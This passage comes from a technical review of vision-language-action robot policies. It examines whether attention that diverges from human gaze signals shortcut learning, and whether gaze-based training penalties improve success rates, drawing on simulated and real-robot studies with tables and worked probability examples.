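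In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a robot policy's attention in failed runs with its attention in successful ones, rather than with human gaze. They tested four vision-language-action models (VLAs), including π0.5 and OpenVLA, on ten simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions. Their monitor tracks how attention moves between objects, aligns this with a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. It stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failing runs and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones.

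A policy's attention often looks abnormal when the policy fails, and detecting this doesn't require an eye tracker. But the abnormal attention may not have caused the failure. When the gripper goes to the wrong object, the camera images change, and attention may change as a result.

### Vision-language models and photographs

VLAs build on vision-language models, so they could inherit some human-like attention from them. Researchers have compared several vision-language models with recorded human gaze, but the people in these studies were looking at pictures or film clips, not handling anything.

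Christian and colleagues included two large models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, alongside the small captioning networks they trained. Their participants either described a photograph or said what a person in it was paying attention to. The table shows agreement with the participants' gaze, where 100 per cent is the average agreement between two participants. The figures in brackets are corrected for the general tendency to look near the centre.

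| Map | Describing the scene | Saying what someone attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% (89%) | 86% (78%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% (32%) | 76% (54%) |
| Average gaze map, same for every photograph | 94% (−3%) | 74% (−2%) |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 80% (72%) | 98% (92%) |

Molmo's attention matches a person's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does. But when people described the scene, a fixed map, identical for every photograph, matched their gaze equally well until Christian and colleagues discounted the centre of the image. Every photograph contained at least one person, and in the second task, outlines of the people matched gaze better than both models did. The team chose the attention head that best matched human gaze and checked that choice on photographs they had set aside. The result shows that Molmo has at least one head with human-like attention,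 but an average over all its heads, as in many robot heatmaps, could look quite different.

An instruction can make a model choose places to look that are closer to those chosen by people with the same goal. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* asked Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to list the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object or to remember the scene. Ten people per task had viewed the same scenes with similar instructions. When the object was present, the points Qwen chose for the search task correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching for the object and at 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene.

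The correlations were still 0.45 and 0.19 when the object was absent, so they apparently reflect some ability to predict where people expect to find things, not just Qwen's ability to locate a stop sign. Maps made from the models' internal attention showed the same pattern, but agreed with human gaze less well than the points the models named.

The models did much worse on the order of fixations. In the search task, their lists of places matched the order in which people looked barely better than a shuffled list did. Order matters greatly in manipulation, where people look at the cup before the plate. Agreement on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a robot policy will attend to the right object at the right time.

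Skipper and Vigliocco (2023), in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, used eye tracking in a study with 600 participants, who watched six-second film clips and judged how likely a given word was to come next. When the scene contained useful clues, attention maps from two transformer models accounted for up to 70 per cent of the variation between participants. The models' attention also tracked where people looked in anticipation of a word. This is some evidence on timing, but the task was to predict words and didn't require participants to guide a hand.

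### Grippers and hands

Heatmaps of robot attention often highlight the gripper. In *World-to-Wrist* (2026), attention falls on the target object, the active gripper and the area where they touch. During one LIBERO-10 task, attention shifted between a can, the gripper and a basket as the robot moved from grasping to releasing. People would also look at the can and then the basket, but they rarely look at their own empty hand as they reach.

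Special training may explain some of this attention to the gripper. The *World-to-Wrist* maps show attention from extra tokens that model the future view from the robot's wrist, where the gripper is bound to matter. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) also reports strong attention to grippers and the objects they handle, after training that used human hands as a cue to where interaction happens. The resulting policy may treat the gripper as it learned to treat a hand. But ordinary policies depend on the gripper too. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, hiding the gripper from π0.5 lowered its success rate by 53 percentage points.

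*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points to a reason. Its policy learned from touch data but has only cameras and joint readings when it runs. While moving a chip, the policy attended to the gripper's fingers next to the chip, where an image can reveal whether the grip is stable. It attended instead to the socket when plugging in a USB connector, and to the writing left beside the eraser when wiping a board. These are only a few example heatmaps, but they fit the idea that a robot without touch has to check its grip by sight.

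Atari games show no hand, but the player controls a character on the screen. Guo and colleagues write that people rarely look at that character. Their examples are more mixed. In Freeway, the agents' attention and the predicted human gaze were both on the chicken that the player steers across the road, and in Frostbite both were on the figure the player controls. People may well watch something they control through a joystick more than their own hand, as beginners do with a new tool.

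If so, attention to the gripper could count as a mismatch when researchers compare a policy with someone who uses their hands, and as a match when they compare it with someone who operates the robot. Researchers could check this with the method of Darwish and colleagues, who multiply the attention on each patch by the fraction of the patch that an object covers, then add up the results for each object. This separates attention to the gripper from attention to the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor and everything else on the table. Applying the same calculation to the operators' gaze in *GazeAct* would show how much they watch the gripper while reaching and while carrying, and whether the policy's attention to it is unusual.

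## Does a mismatch mean the policy relies on a shortcut?

Suppose a policy for putting a cup on a plate attends strongly to a blue bowl beside the plate, and operators doing the same task never look at the bowl. Concluding that the policy uses the bowl as a shortcut for finding the plate requires three assumptions. The first is that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that the robot's movement depends on the bowl. The second is that because the operators didn't fixate on the bowl, they didn't use it. The third is that anything people don't use is also irrelevant for the robot, so the bowl predicts the right movement only by an accident of the training data.

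### Other explanations for the bright bowl

The heatmap may be misleading. The bowl's patch could be an attention sink, or its vector could contain information about the plate from earlier layers. Gradients do not reliably solve this problem. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared gradient estimates with direct measurements in two VLAs. They altered the instruction, such as by swapping "left" and "right", and used gradients to estimate how much each layer of the action-producing part contributed to the resulting change in error. They then measured the contributions directly by copying the original values back into one layer at a time. The estimates and measurements correlated at 0.95 in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but at 0.09 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test concerned layers and instructions, not image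 patches, but gradient heatmaps rely on similar approximations.

The second assumption fails if the operators tracked the bowl in peripheral vision or remembered where it was. The gaze record may also be misleading, either because *GazeAct* uses substitute gaze points in its wrist views or because inexperienced operators watch the gripper too much.

The third assumption fails when the robot has good reasons to use something that people don't. For example, Shi and colleagues found that π0.5 depends on seeing the gripper. A policy can also have good reason to use a landmark. If a plate rack is bolted to the counter 20 centimetres from the sink, the sink is a reliable guide to the rack and may be easier to see. In a kitchen where the rack can move, relying on the sink is a shortcut. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends partly on the situations the robot will meet, which neither a heatmap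 nor a gaze map shows.

### Policies that take the camera angle for the task

Even so, it is often reasonable to suspect a shortcut, because robot policies learn them easily. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The collection includes both tasks, but in different datasets.

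The team attributes such errors to how the collection was assembled. Each contributing dataset has its own scenes and cameras and usually covers a small set of tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset. A scene's appearance is therefore a strong clue to which dataset it belongs to, and so to which task is likely.

For two datasets of equal size that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the strength of this link is

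link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within both datasets, measured as entropy in bits. The link is 1 if each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, since the viewpoint then gives away the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link drops to 0.33. The formula assumes that viewpoint and task vary independently within each dataset. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own, a small VLA called MiniVLA stopped succeeding altogether on new combinations.

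They also produced the shortcut on a real robot. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, filmed by the right one. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations and then tested each instruction with the camera that had filmed the other task. People scored videos of the trials, giving 1 point if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

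| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Same, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| Same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0.00 | 75% |

With only ten trials per condition, these figures are rough, but the differences are large. Adding the third object helped even though the team recorded no new demonstrations of the first two. The policy apparently stopped using the viewpoint to identify the task once one task appeared from both sides.

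*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulated version of this experiment with more models. Each policy learned two tasks, picking up a bowl from one of two places, and each task had its own camera angle. In the test with swapped angles, a run counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong place. The figures below are for the largest difference between the two angles. SmolVLA is a much smaller VLA than π0, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design built on an older vision-language model.

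| Policy | Success, familiar angle | Success, swapped angle | Shortcut, swapped angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

All four policies did badly with swapped angles, but SmolVLA never went to the wrong place. A steep drop in success after a change of scene is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The changed trials in *GazeAct* have the same problem. Results differ greatly between models trained on the same data, so the data can't fully explain them. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that makes it harder to infer the task from the image vectors, and it reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99 per cent to zero.

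*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another VLA. The model never succeeded with swapped angles and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Training it to predict how the task would unfold, in a form that leaves out camera and background, raised success to 58 per cent and lowered the shortcut score to 0.05.

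This kind of shortcut would be hard to find with a heatmap, because a camera angle has no single location in the image. It changes the shape of the table, the position of the robot and the appearance of the bowl, so a policy could recognise the angle from patches that people also look at. Comparing the heatmap with gaze works better for cues that occupy their own patch of the image, such as the blue bowl.

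### Policies that hardly need the instruction

In the camera experiments, researchers created the shortcut on purpose. Ordinary training data can have a similar effect, because each scene often comes with only one task. *APT* (2026) shows why training does little to prevent this. Suppose ε is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the scene. Then the best policy that sees only the images has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction:

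loss with images and instruction ≤ loss with images only ≤ loss with images and instruction + ε

If every scene in the data comes with a single instruction, ε is zero, and a policy that never uses the instruction can fit the demonstrations perfectly. If two instructions are equally common in every scene, ε is 0.69, and ignoring the instruction can make the fit worse. *APT* also argues that training tends to find the images-only solution because it is simpler. This claim is plausible but doesn't follow from the inequality.

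In *LangForce* (2026), a model that saw only images succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that also received instructions. On LIBERO, all the VLAs in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) kept high success rates without an instruction, at least where the task can be inferred from the scene. In the same study, when the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, the robot still moved towards the object from the original task.

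Other tests of changed instructions give similar results. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a policy went for the wrong object in about 70 per cent of episodes. In one, it had to fetch the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but reached for the bag of chips it had learned to fetch in that scene. Training the policy to locate the target explicitly reduced such errors to 42–46 per cent. Darwish and colleagues wrote 24 feasible new instructions for a LIBERO kitchen, and none of the four VLAs they tested completed any of them. In 17 cases, OpenVLA did a task from its training instead.

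A comparison with gaze could help here. A person asked for the oatmeal would look at the oatmeal, while a policy heading for the chips would probably attend to the chips. But the mismatch appears only because someone changed the instruction; with the original one, both the person and the policy would focus on the chips.

### Attention in failed runs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that attention to the wrong places is associated with failure, in *DTP* (Distracting Token Pruning). They studied three VLAs, SpatialVLA, Nora and UniVLA, mostly on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tasks. At each step, they divided the image into an "important" and an "unimportant" region and added up the policy's attention to the unimportant one. In all three models, this sum was higher in failed runs than in successful ones (p < 0.001), most clearly in the middle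 of a run, when the robot grasps and moves the object.

Li and colleagues computed these regions from the models, without human input. For SpatialVLA and Nora, they averaged the attention from the instruction's words to each patch in a few chosen layers, suppressed the corners, smoothed the result and kept the highest-scoring patches. UniVLA's instruction can't attend to the image, so they compared the vectors of words and patches instead. The important region covered 43 per cent of the image for SpatialVLA, 50 per cent for UniVLA and 63 per cent for Nora. High "unimportant" attention therefore means that the part of the model producing actions attends to different patches from those selected using the instruction. A person might still look at those patches. The gripper, for example, could fall into the unimportant region because most instructions don't mention it.

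The team first tried to choose the patches by inspecting attention maps themselves. They gave up partly because it took too long and partly because, they write, human intuition about good attention "may not align with the model's preferences". The second reason directly challenges the use of human gaze as a standard.

The difference between failed and successful runs has other possible explanations. Li and colleagues seem to have pooled several tasks, so a difficult, cluttered scene could cause both more failures and more scattered attention. The failure may also have changed the attention, rather than the attention causing the failure. If Li and colleagues counted every step as a separate observation, the p-value would overstate the evidence, because steps from the same run resemble one another. The pattern also isn't universal, since the attention of Guo and colleagues' Atari agents became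 more human-like before failures in some games.

To test whether the attention did any harm, the team hid the distracting patches and had the model produce the action again. A patch counted as distracting if it was in the unimportant region and its attention exceeded a set multiple of the highest attention in the important region. The table shows average success on four tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel.

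| Patches removed | SpatialVLA | Nora | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 6.2% | 68.7% |
| Distracting ones | 37.5% | 11.5% | 74.0% |
| Distracting ones, with no smoothing or corner suppression | 29.2% | 4.2% | 67.7% |
| Random ones from the unimportant region | 17.7% | 5.2% | 62.5% |
| Random ones from anywhere | 15.6% | 3.1% | 53.1% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 runs per task, or 96 per model, so the improvements amount to 8, 5 and 5 extra successes. Any one of these could be luck, but Nora also improved on all four sets of LIBERO tasks, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, which makes it more likely that the method has some real effect.

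It is less clear why hiding the distracting patches helps. Removing random patches from the unimportant region lowered success in all three models, so that region probably contained things the policies needed. The benefit also disappeared without the smoothing and corner suppression, two adjustments the researchers added by hand. Some of the distracting patches may have been attention sinks, in which case hiding them would have shifted their large share of attention to other patches.

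The improvement also does not show that the policies used the patches as shortcuts. In scenes like those in the training data, a shortcut leads to the right action, so hiding its cue should make the policy worse. SIMPLER's scenes differ slightly from the real ones the policies learned from, so a shortcut could already have been failing there, and hiding its cue could help. But hiding patches that only added noise would also improve the policy.

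### The right object for the wrong reason

A policy may be using a shortcut even if its heatmap agrees with human gaze. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five of the policies almost always first closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but went to the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

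To find out why the policies went to the old location, the team kept the original scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the object from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. These three had learned to associate an object's name with a location.

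Yet π0.5 had evidently located the object in the image. When the team moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name that fell on its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. Across nine moved objects, attention from the object's name to its new position was 6.4 times the image average. A heatmap of this attention would therefore have matched a person's gaze, even though the arm usually went somewhere else.

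Zhang and colleagues then cut two connections in π0.5, one at a time. By a stricter count that left out two ambiguous cases, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. When the image patches could no longer receive information from the instruction, the number fell to 0. When the action tokens could no longer attend to the instruction directly, it rose to 64. The unaltered policy was already using the object's actual position, but the direct connection from instruction to action often overrode it.

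The second cut more than doubled the number of correct reaches but hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the moved object. A heatmap drawn from the action tokens would therefore look much the same before and after the shortcut was weakened. These tokens mostly attended to objects close to the gripper, especially through the wrist camera, so this heatmap would often differ from the gaze of a person looking ahead to a distant target. The two heatmaps could differ in whether they match human gaze, even for the same policy in the same scene.

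The shortcut was also hard to detect in familiar scenes. With the direct connection cut, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original layouts, because both routes led to the same place. Comparing attention with gaze in such scenes would therefore be a poor way to look for this shortcut.

A policy that returns to a familiar place may still be using vision to guide its movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, labelled 381 runs of π0.5 in which they had altered the scene or the instruction. In 69 per cent, the robot followed a behaviour from its training, and in 27 per cent it did roughly what the new situation required. In nine of the runs, they both swapped two objects and shifted them by ten centimetres. Each time, the robot adjusted to the shift, which shows that it was using vision, but it went for the wrong object, the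 one now near the requested object's old place. If the action tokens attended to that wrong object, a mismatch with human gaze would correctly indicate a problem.

A shortcut can depend on the same object that people look at. Gerigk and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a cup on the left or right of a table as instructed, using a purple cup in every demonstration for the left and a green one for the right. A person would look at the cup to pick it up, and a policy could look at the same patches to choose a side by colour. When the team swapped the colours, SmolVLA-V1 chose the side by colour in 17.5 per cent of trials, and its success rate fell from 95 to 57.5 per cent. SmolVLA never chose by colour. When the training demonstrations with the purple cup also had a blue towel in the background, the shortcut rate rose to 100 per cent for SmolVLA-V1 and 27.5 per cent for SmolVLA. A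 heatmap might have revealed that a policy relied on the towel, but probably not that it relied on the cup's colour.

Forcing a policy's attention away from a cue doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. In the camera-angle experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the actions to the image, so that the instruction received a much larger share of the attention. π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of runs and π0.5 in 79 per cent. A likely reason is that these models' instruction tokens also pick up information from the image, so the camera angle can still reach the actions through them.

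### How much a mismatch should change the estimate

A mismatch is stronger evidence of a shortcut when shortcuts are common and when the attention of policies without one rarely differs from human gaze. No study appears to have measured how often it differs in those policies, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30 per cent of policies use a shortcut, and a mismatch appears in 80 per cent of those and in 40 per cent of the rest, where it has other causes such as attention to the gripper.

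| Out of 1,000 invented policies | Mismatch | No mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a shortcut | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Use no shortcut | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 policies with a mismatch, 240 use a shortcut. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of a shortcut from 30 to 46 per cent, so it is still slightly more likely that the policy doesn't use one. If there is no mismatch, the probability falls to 12.5 per cent.

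Better comparisons would make a mismatch more informative. If researchers left out substitute gaze points and stopped counting attention to the gripper as an error, the rate of mismatches among sound policies might fall from 40 to 10 per cent. The probability that a policy with a mismatch relies on a shortcut would then be 77 per cent. But if many shortcuts depend on the camera angle or the handled object, a mismatch might appear in only half of the policies that use one. If the rate among sound policies stayed at 40 per cent, the probability would then be 35 per cent, barely above the starting point.

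The result also depends on how likely the policy was thought to rely on a shortcut before the mismatch was seen. For a policy trained on scenes that each come with a single task, 70 per cent might be a fairer guess than 30. With the original mismatch rates, a mismatch would then raise the probability to 82 per cent.

A direct test can give much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a mismatch does. Suppose researchers take the 520 policies with a mismatch and move the object that the heatmap highlights, such as the blue bowl, while leaving everything the task requires where it is. If the robot's movement wrongly shifts with the bowl in 90 per cent of the policies that use a shortcut and 5 per cent of the others, 230 policies fail the test, and 216 of them, or 94 per cent, use a shortcut.

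## Does a policy improve when it is trained to attend where people look?

Moving the blue bowl tests whether a policy uses the bowl. Researchers can also change the attention directly, by training one copy of a policy in the ordinary way and another with a penalty for attending where people don't look. If the second copy succeeds more often, especially in changed scenes, the first copy's mismatch with human gaze probably hurt its performance. This conclusion holds only if the improvement came from the change in attention, because an extra training signal can help or harm a policy in other ways.

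### The gaze penalty

Pani and colleagues and Pani and Yang both add gaze regularization to the ordinary training loss:

loss = action loss + λ KL(G‖S)

The action loss measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrated ones. G is the gaze map, S is the policy's attention from the instruction to the image patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is taken from gaze to attention, so it mainly penalises giving too little attention to patches that people looked at. After training, the policy runs without gaze data.

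Training lowers the KL by adjusting the raw scores that go into the softmax. The KL changes with each patch's score at a rate of S − G, the attention on the patch minus the gaze on it. In the earlier example, the operator's gaze was (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and policy A's attention was (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the rates are −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The penalty therefore pushes the cup's score up three times as hard as the plate's, and pushes the table's and wall's scores down. The KL is multiplied by λ before it is added to the loss, so a KL of 2 adds 0.002 if λ is 0.001 and 20 if λ is 10.

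S is computed from a single vector that summarises the instruction, not from the action tokens, so training could lower the penalty somewhat just by changing how the network forms that vector. A closer match with gaze, such as the rise in overlap from 19 to 51 per cent, therefore does not prove that the policy acts on different information. Success rates are better evidence that the penalty affected the robot's movements.

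### Operators' gaze on a real robot

*GazeAct* contains 12,000 demonstrations of tasks from homes, hospitals, kitchens, laboratories and sports. Each lasts about 30 seconds, for a total of 100 hours. Pani and colleagues compare this with DAA, an earlier dataset of 224,210 demonstrations with recorded gaze, but each has only one view and they average 2.4 seconds.

The team trained π0.5 with and without the gaze penalty, using the same demonstrations and number of training steps. They then ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks, half the time in familiar scenes and half in changed ones.

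| Scenes | Ordinary π0.5 | π0.5 trained with gaze | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 |
| Changed | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% | 10.5 |

Success rose in all 18 tasks, with gains ranging from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 points for putting a cup on a plate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two versions overlap in every task except the cup task, but gains in all 18 would be very unlikely by chance. The intervals account for chance variation between trials, but not for differences between training runs.

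Training with gaze improved the policy no more in changed scenes than in familiar ones. Performance dropped by 15.5 points from familiar to changed scenes without gaze training and by 16.5 points with it. A policy that stopped using a shortcut should improve mainly when the scene changes. Training with gaze evidently made the policy better at these tasks, but there is little sign that it did so by removing shortcuts.

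Pani and colleagues argue that gaze helps most when a task depends on small objects, contact points or target regions. The gains for opening a rice cooker (16 points) and picking up a syringe (15 points) fit this claim. But placing a test tube on a stand surely depends on contact points too, and it improved by only 4 points.

The penalty also raised OpenVLA's average on six of the tasks from 45.2 to 55.7 per cent. For LIBERO-Spatial, the team recorded the gaze of people who watched demonstrations instead of controlling the robot. Training with their gaze raised success from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent, and results improved on all ten tasks. Apparently the gaze doesn't have to come from the person doing the task, even though spectators look at things at somewhat different times.

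### Other targets for attention

A penalty on attention might improve a policy no matter which target it pulls attention toward. To test this, Pani and colleagues replaced the operators' gaze with other targets on six of the tasks. They also varied the strength of the penalty.

| Target for attention | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.5% |
| Operators' gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
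| Operators' gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Operators' gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by a model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

Concentrating attention in the middle of the image made the policy slightly worse, so the benefit of gaze doesn't come from concentration alone. It doesn't come from having just any penalty either, since the one that spread attention equally made the policy 10 points worse. These results show that a policy gets worse when training pulls its attention to useless places, but they don't compare gaze with another good target.

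Predicted gaze is the only serious alternative to recorded gaze in the table, and it produced more than half of the improvement. Recorded gaze did better by 6.3 points. If each version had 100 trials per task, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so recorded gaze probably is better. Its lead might have been larger if about a quarter of its targets in the wrist views had not been substitutes at the centre of the image.

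The penalty helps only when it is weak. Making it ten times stronger removed the benefit, and a very strong penalty made the policy worse on every task. This counts somewhat against the idea that the ordinary policy failed because its attention was far from human gaze, since closer agreement should then have kept helping. The policy may need to see things that people don't look at, such as the gripper, or a strong penalty may interfere with learning the movements.

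The choice of λ could also have inflated the main result, because the six tasks used to compare values of λ are among the 18. The average gain was 14 points on those six tasks and a still substantial 8.75 points on the other twelve.

### Predicted gaze in simulation

Pani and Yang trained π0 with synthetic gaze and tested it on four sets of LIBERO tasks. The averages below are over three training runs.

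| Tasks | Ordinary π0 | Weak penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9% | 95.5% | 88.4% | 44.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 91.7% | 97.3% | 90.8% | 50.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 84.3% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 41.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1% | 77.9% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| Average | 82.0% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 41.6% |

The penalty strengths were again 0.001, 0.01 and 10, and again only the weakest clearly helped. OpenVLA improved less, from 68.5 to 74.2 per cent.

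The effect varied widely across the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the robot has to pick up a bowl from different places. Success rose from 50 to 100 per cent with the bowl next to the plate, and from 70.3 to 100 with it on a wooden cabinet. These two tasks account for about five sixths of the net gain. Success didn't change on four tasks and fell on two, from 100 to 91.3 per cent with the bowl on a cookie box and from 80 to 73.3 with it in a drawer. Pani and Yang show one failure in which the policy attended to the cabinet's handle instead of the bowl, and suggest that better gaze predictions would help.

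Fine-tuning the predictor on the spectators' recorded gaze made little difference overall. The resulting policy succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent before. Success on the drawer task recovered to 78.3 per cent, still just below the ordinary policy's rate. Recorded gaze made a difference in *GazeAct* but not here, perhaps because a policy that already succeeds about 95 per cent of the time has little room to improve.

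Pani and Yang found almost no benefit from training with maps from a different gaze predictor, DeepGaze. The policy scored 86.3 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 85.9 without any gaze. DeepGaze works from a single still image, whereas their usual predictor takes in a short video and learned from people doing tasks. Both imitate human gaze, so the maps apparently have to reflect what matters for the task, not just resemble human gaze in general.

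The result also depends on which layers the penalty acts on. When Pani and Yang applied it to attention averaged over all layers, instead of to the last layer's attention, success was only 87 per cent.

In the robustness tests, the version trained with gaze lost 6.4 points on LIBERO-Spatial under different lighting, and the ordinary version lost 8.7. With camera noise, the gaze-trained version lost 4.2 points and the ordinary version 3.8. With one camera blanked out, they lost 31.2 and 29.6. These tests don't involve shortcuts in the strict sense, because none of the changes separates a misleading cue from the right one, as moving the plate away from the blue bowl would.

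Pani and Yang also report gains of 8 to 12 points in three tasks on a real robot. But they write in their appendix that they have not yet evaluated the method on a physical robot, so these figures call for some caution.

### A cue that the players never looked at

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, added a known shortcut to 15 Atari games to test whether gaze can steer a policy away from it. They recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play, along with the players' gaze, and trained policies to imitate the play. In one version, every image showed the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action many times, so a policy can imitate them well by copying the displayed action, but when it plays by itself it tends to get stuck repeating its own moves.

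These policies are convolutional networks, which don't have attention weights, so the team built a map from the last layer of the image encoder. They averaged the absolute values of its activations at each place in the image, then applied a softmax. The penalty is the squared difference between this map and the gaze map. The gaze map also includes gaze points from the frames just before and after, drawn as fainter, wider spots.

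The table shows the average improvement over ordinary imitation in the same version of the games. OREO, which does not use gaze, finds objects in the image and hides some at random during training. GMD uses gaze to select which parts of the network to switch off during training.

| Method | Normal games | Games with the planted cue |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
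| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD and GABRIL together | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

OREO did as well as GABRIL in the normal games but fell well behind when a misleading cue was planted in them. Averaged over the 15 games, the cue lowered the ordinary policy's score by 30 per cent, OREO's by 31 per cent and GABRIL's by 22 per cent. Gaze therefore reduced the harm from the shortcut, but about three quarters of the harm remained. The success rates in *GazeAct* couldn't show this reduction. In Demon Attack, the cue still lowered GABRIL's score from 1,123 to 437.

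Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain the effect with a short proof. They assume that gaze ignores confounders, meaning anything that goes along with the right action without being a reason for it. Formally, if s stands for the things that matter and t and t′ for two settings of the confounders, then

P(gaze | do(s, t)) = P(gaze | do(s, t′))

where "do" means that someone sets these things on purpose. Suppose also that the network's image features contain exactly the same information as the gaze map. Changing the confounders then can't change the gaze map, so it can't change the features or the action either.

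The team acknowledges that neither condition holds fully in practice. Experts are sometimes distracted, and a gaze map doesn't contain enough information to act on. For example, the fact that someone looked at a cup doesn't determine how a robot should turn its gripper. The features must therefore contain more information than the gaze map, and some of the extra information can come from the confounder.

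The experiment was also unusually favourable to the assumption. The team seems to have added the displays to the recordings afterwards. If so, the players never saw them and had no reason to look there, but a robot operator sees the blue bowl and may glance at it. When the misleading cue is the colour of the cup itself, the penalty would pull the policy's attention towards that cue.

The team also trained policies on 200 recorded drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. GABRIL improved the driving score by about 8 percentage points on both familiar and new routes, more than any other gaze method they tested. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors. The team did not plant a cue in this experiment, so it is closer to real use but provides less evidence about shortcuts.

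### Masks made without an eye tracker

If gaze helps because it marks the relevant objects, a program that finds those objects might do as well. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to describe the task from frames of a demonstration and list the objects that might appear. A detector then located these objects in every frame, and the model picked out the ones that mattered for the demonstrated action. The team placed a blurred spot on each, with fainter and wider spots for its positions in earlier frames, and penalised the policy's image encoder for responding strongly outside these spots.

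The method was tested on a robot arm with 100 demonstrations per task and ten trials per condition. In the confounded versions, irrelevant objects were in the background.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift a carrot, confounded | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pull a pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pull a pot, confounded | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

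The confounded carrot task had only ten trials per policy, but if the two policies were equally good, a difference as large as the one observed would arise only about 2 per cent of the time. Over all four conditions, successes rose from 8 to 28 out of 40.

Gong and colleagues also used the CARLA recordings from *GABRIL*, which let them compare their maps with human gaze. AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, about 2 points more than the best gaze method in each case. Those leads are smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, so the methods effectively tied. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because GABRIL pulls the encoder's responses towards a map while AutoFocus-IL only suppresses responses outside it. The way the maps were built had a much larger effect, as removing the fading spots from earlier frames lowered AutoFocus-IL's average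 over four driving conditions from 41.0 to 28.3.

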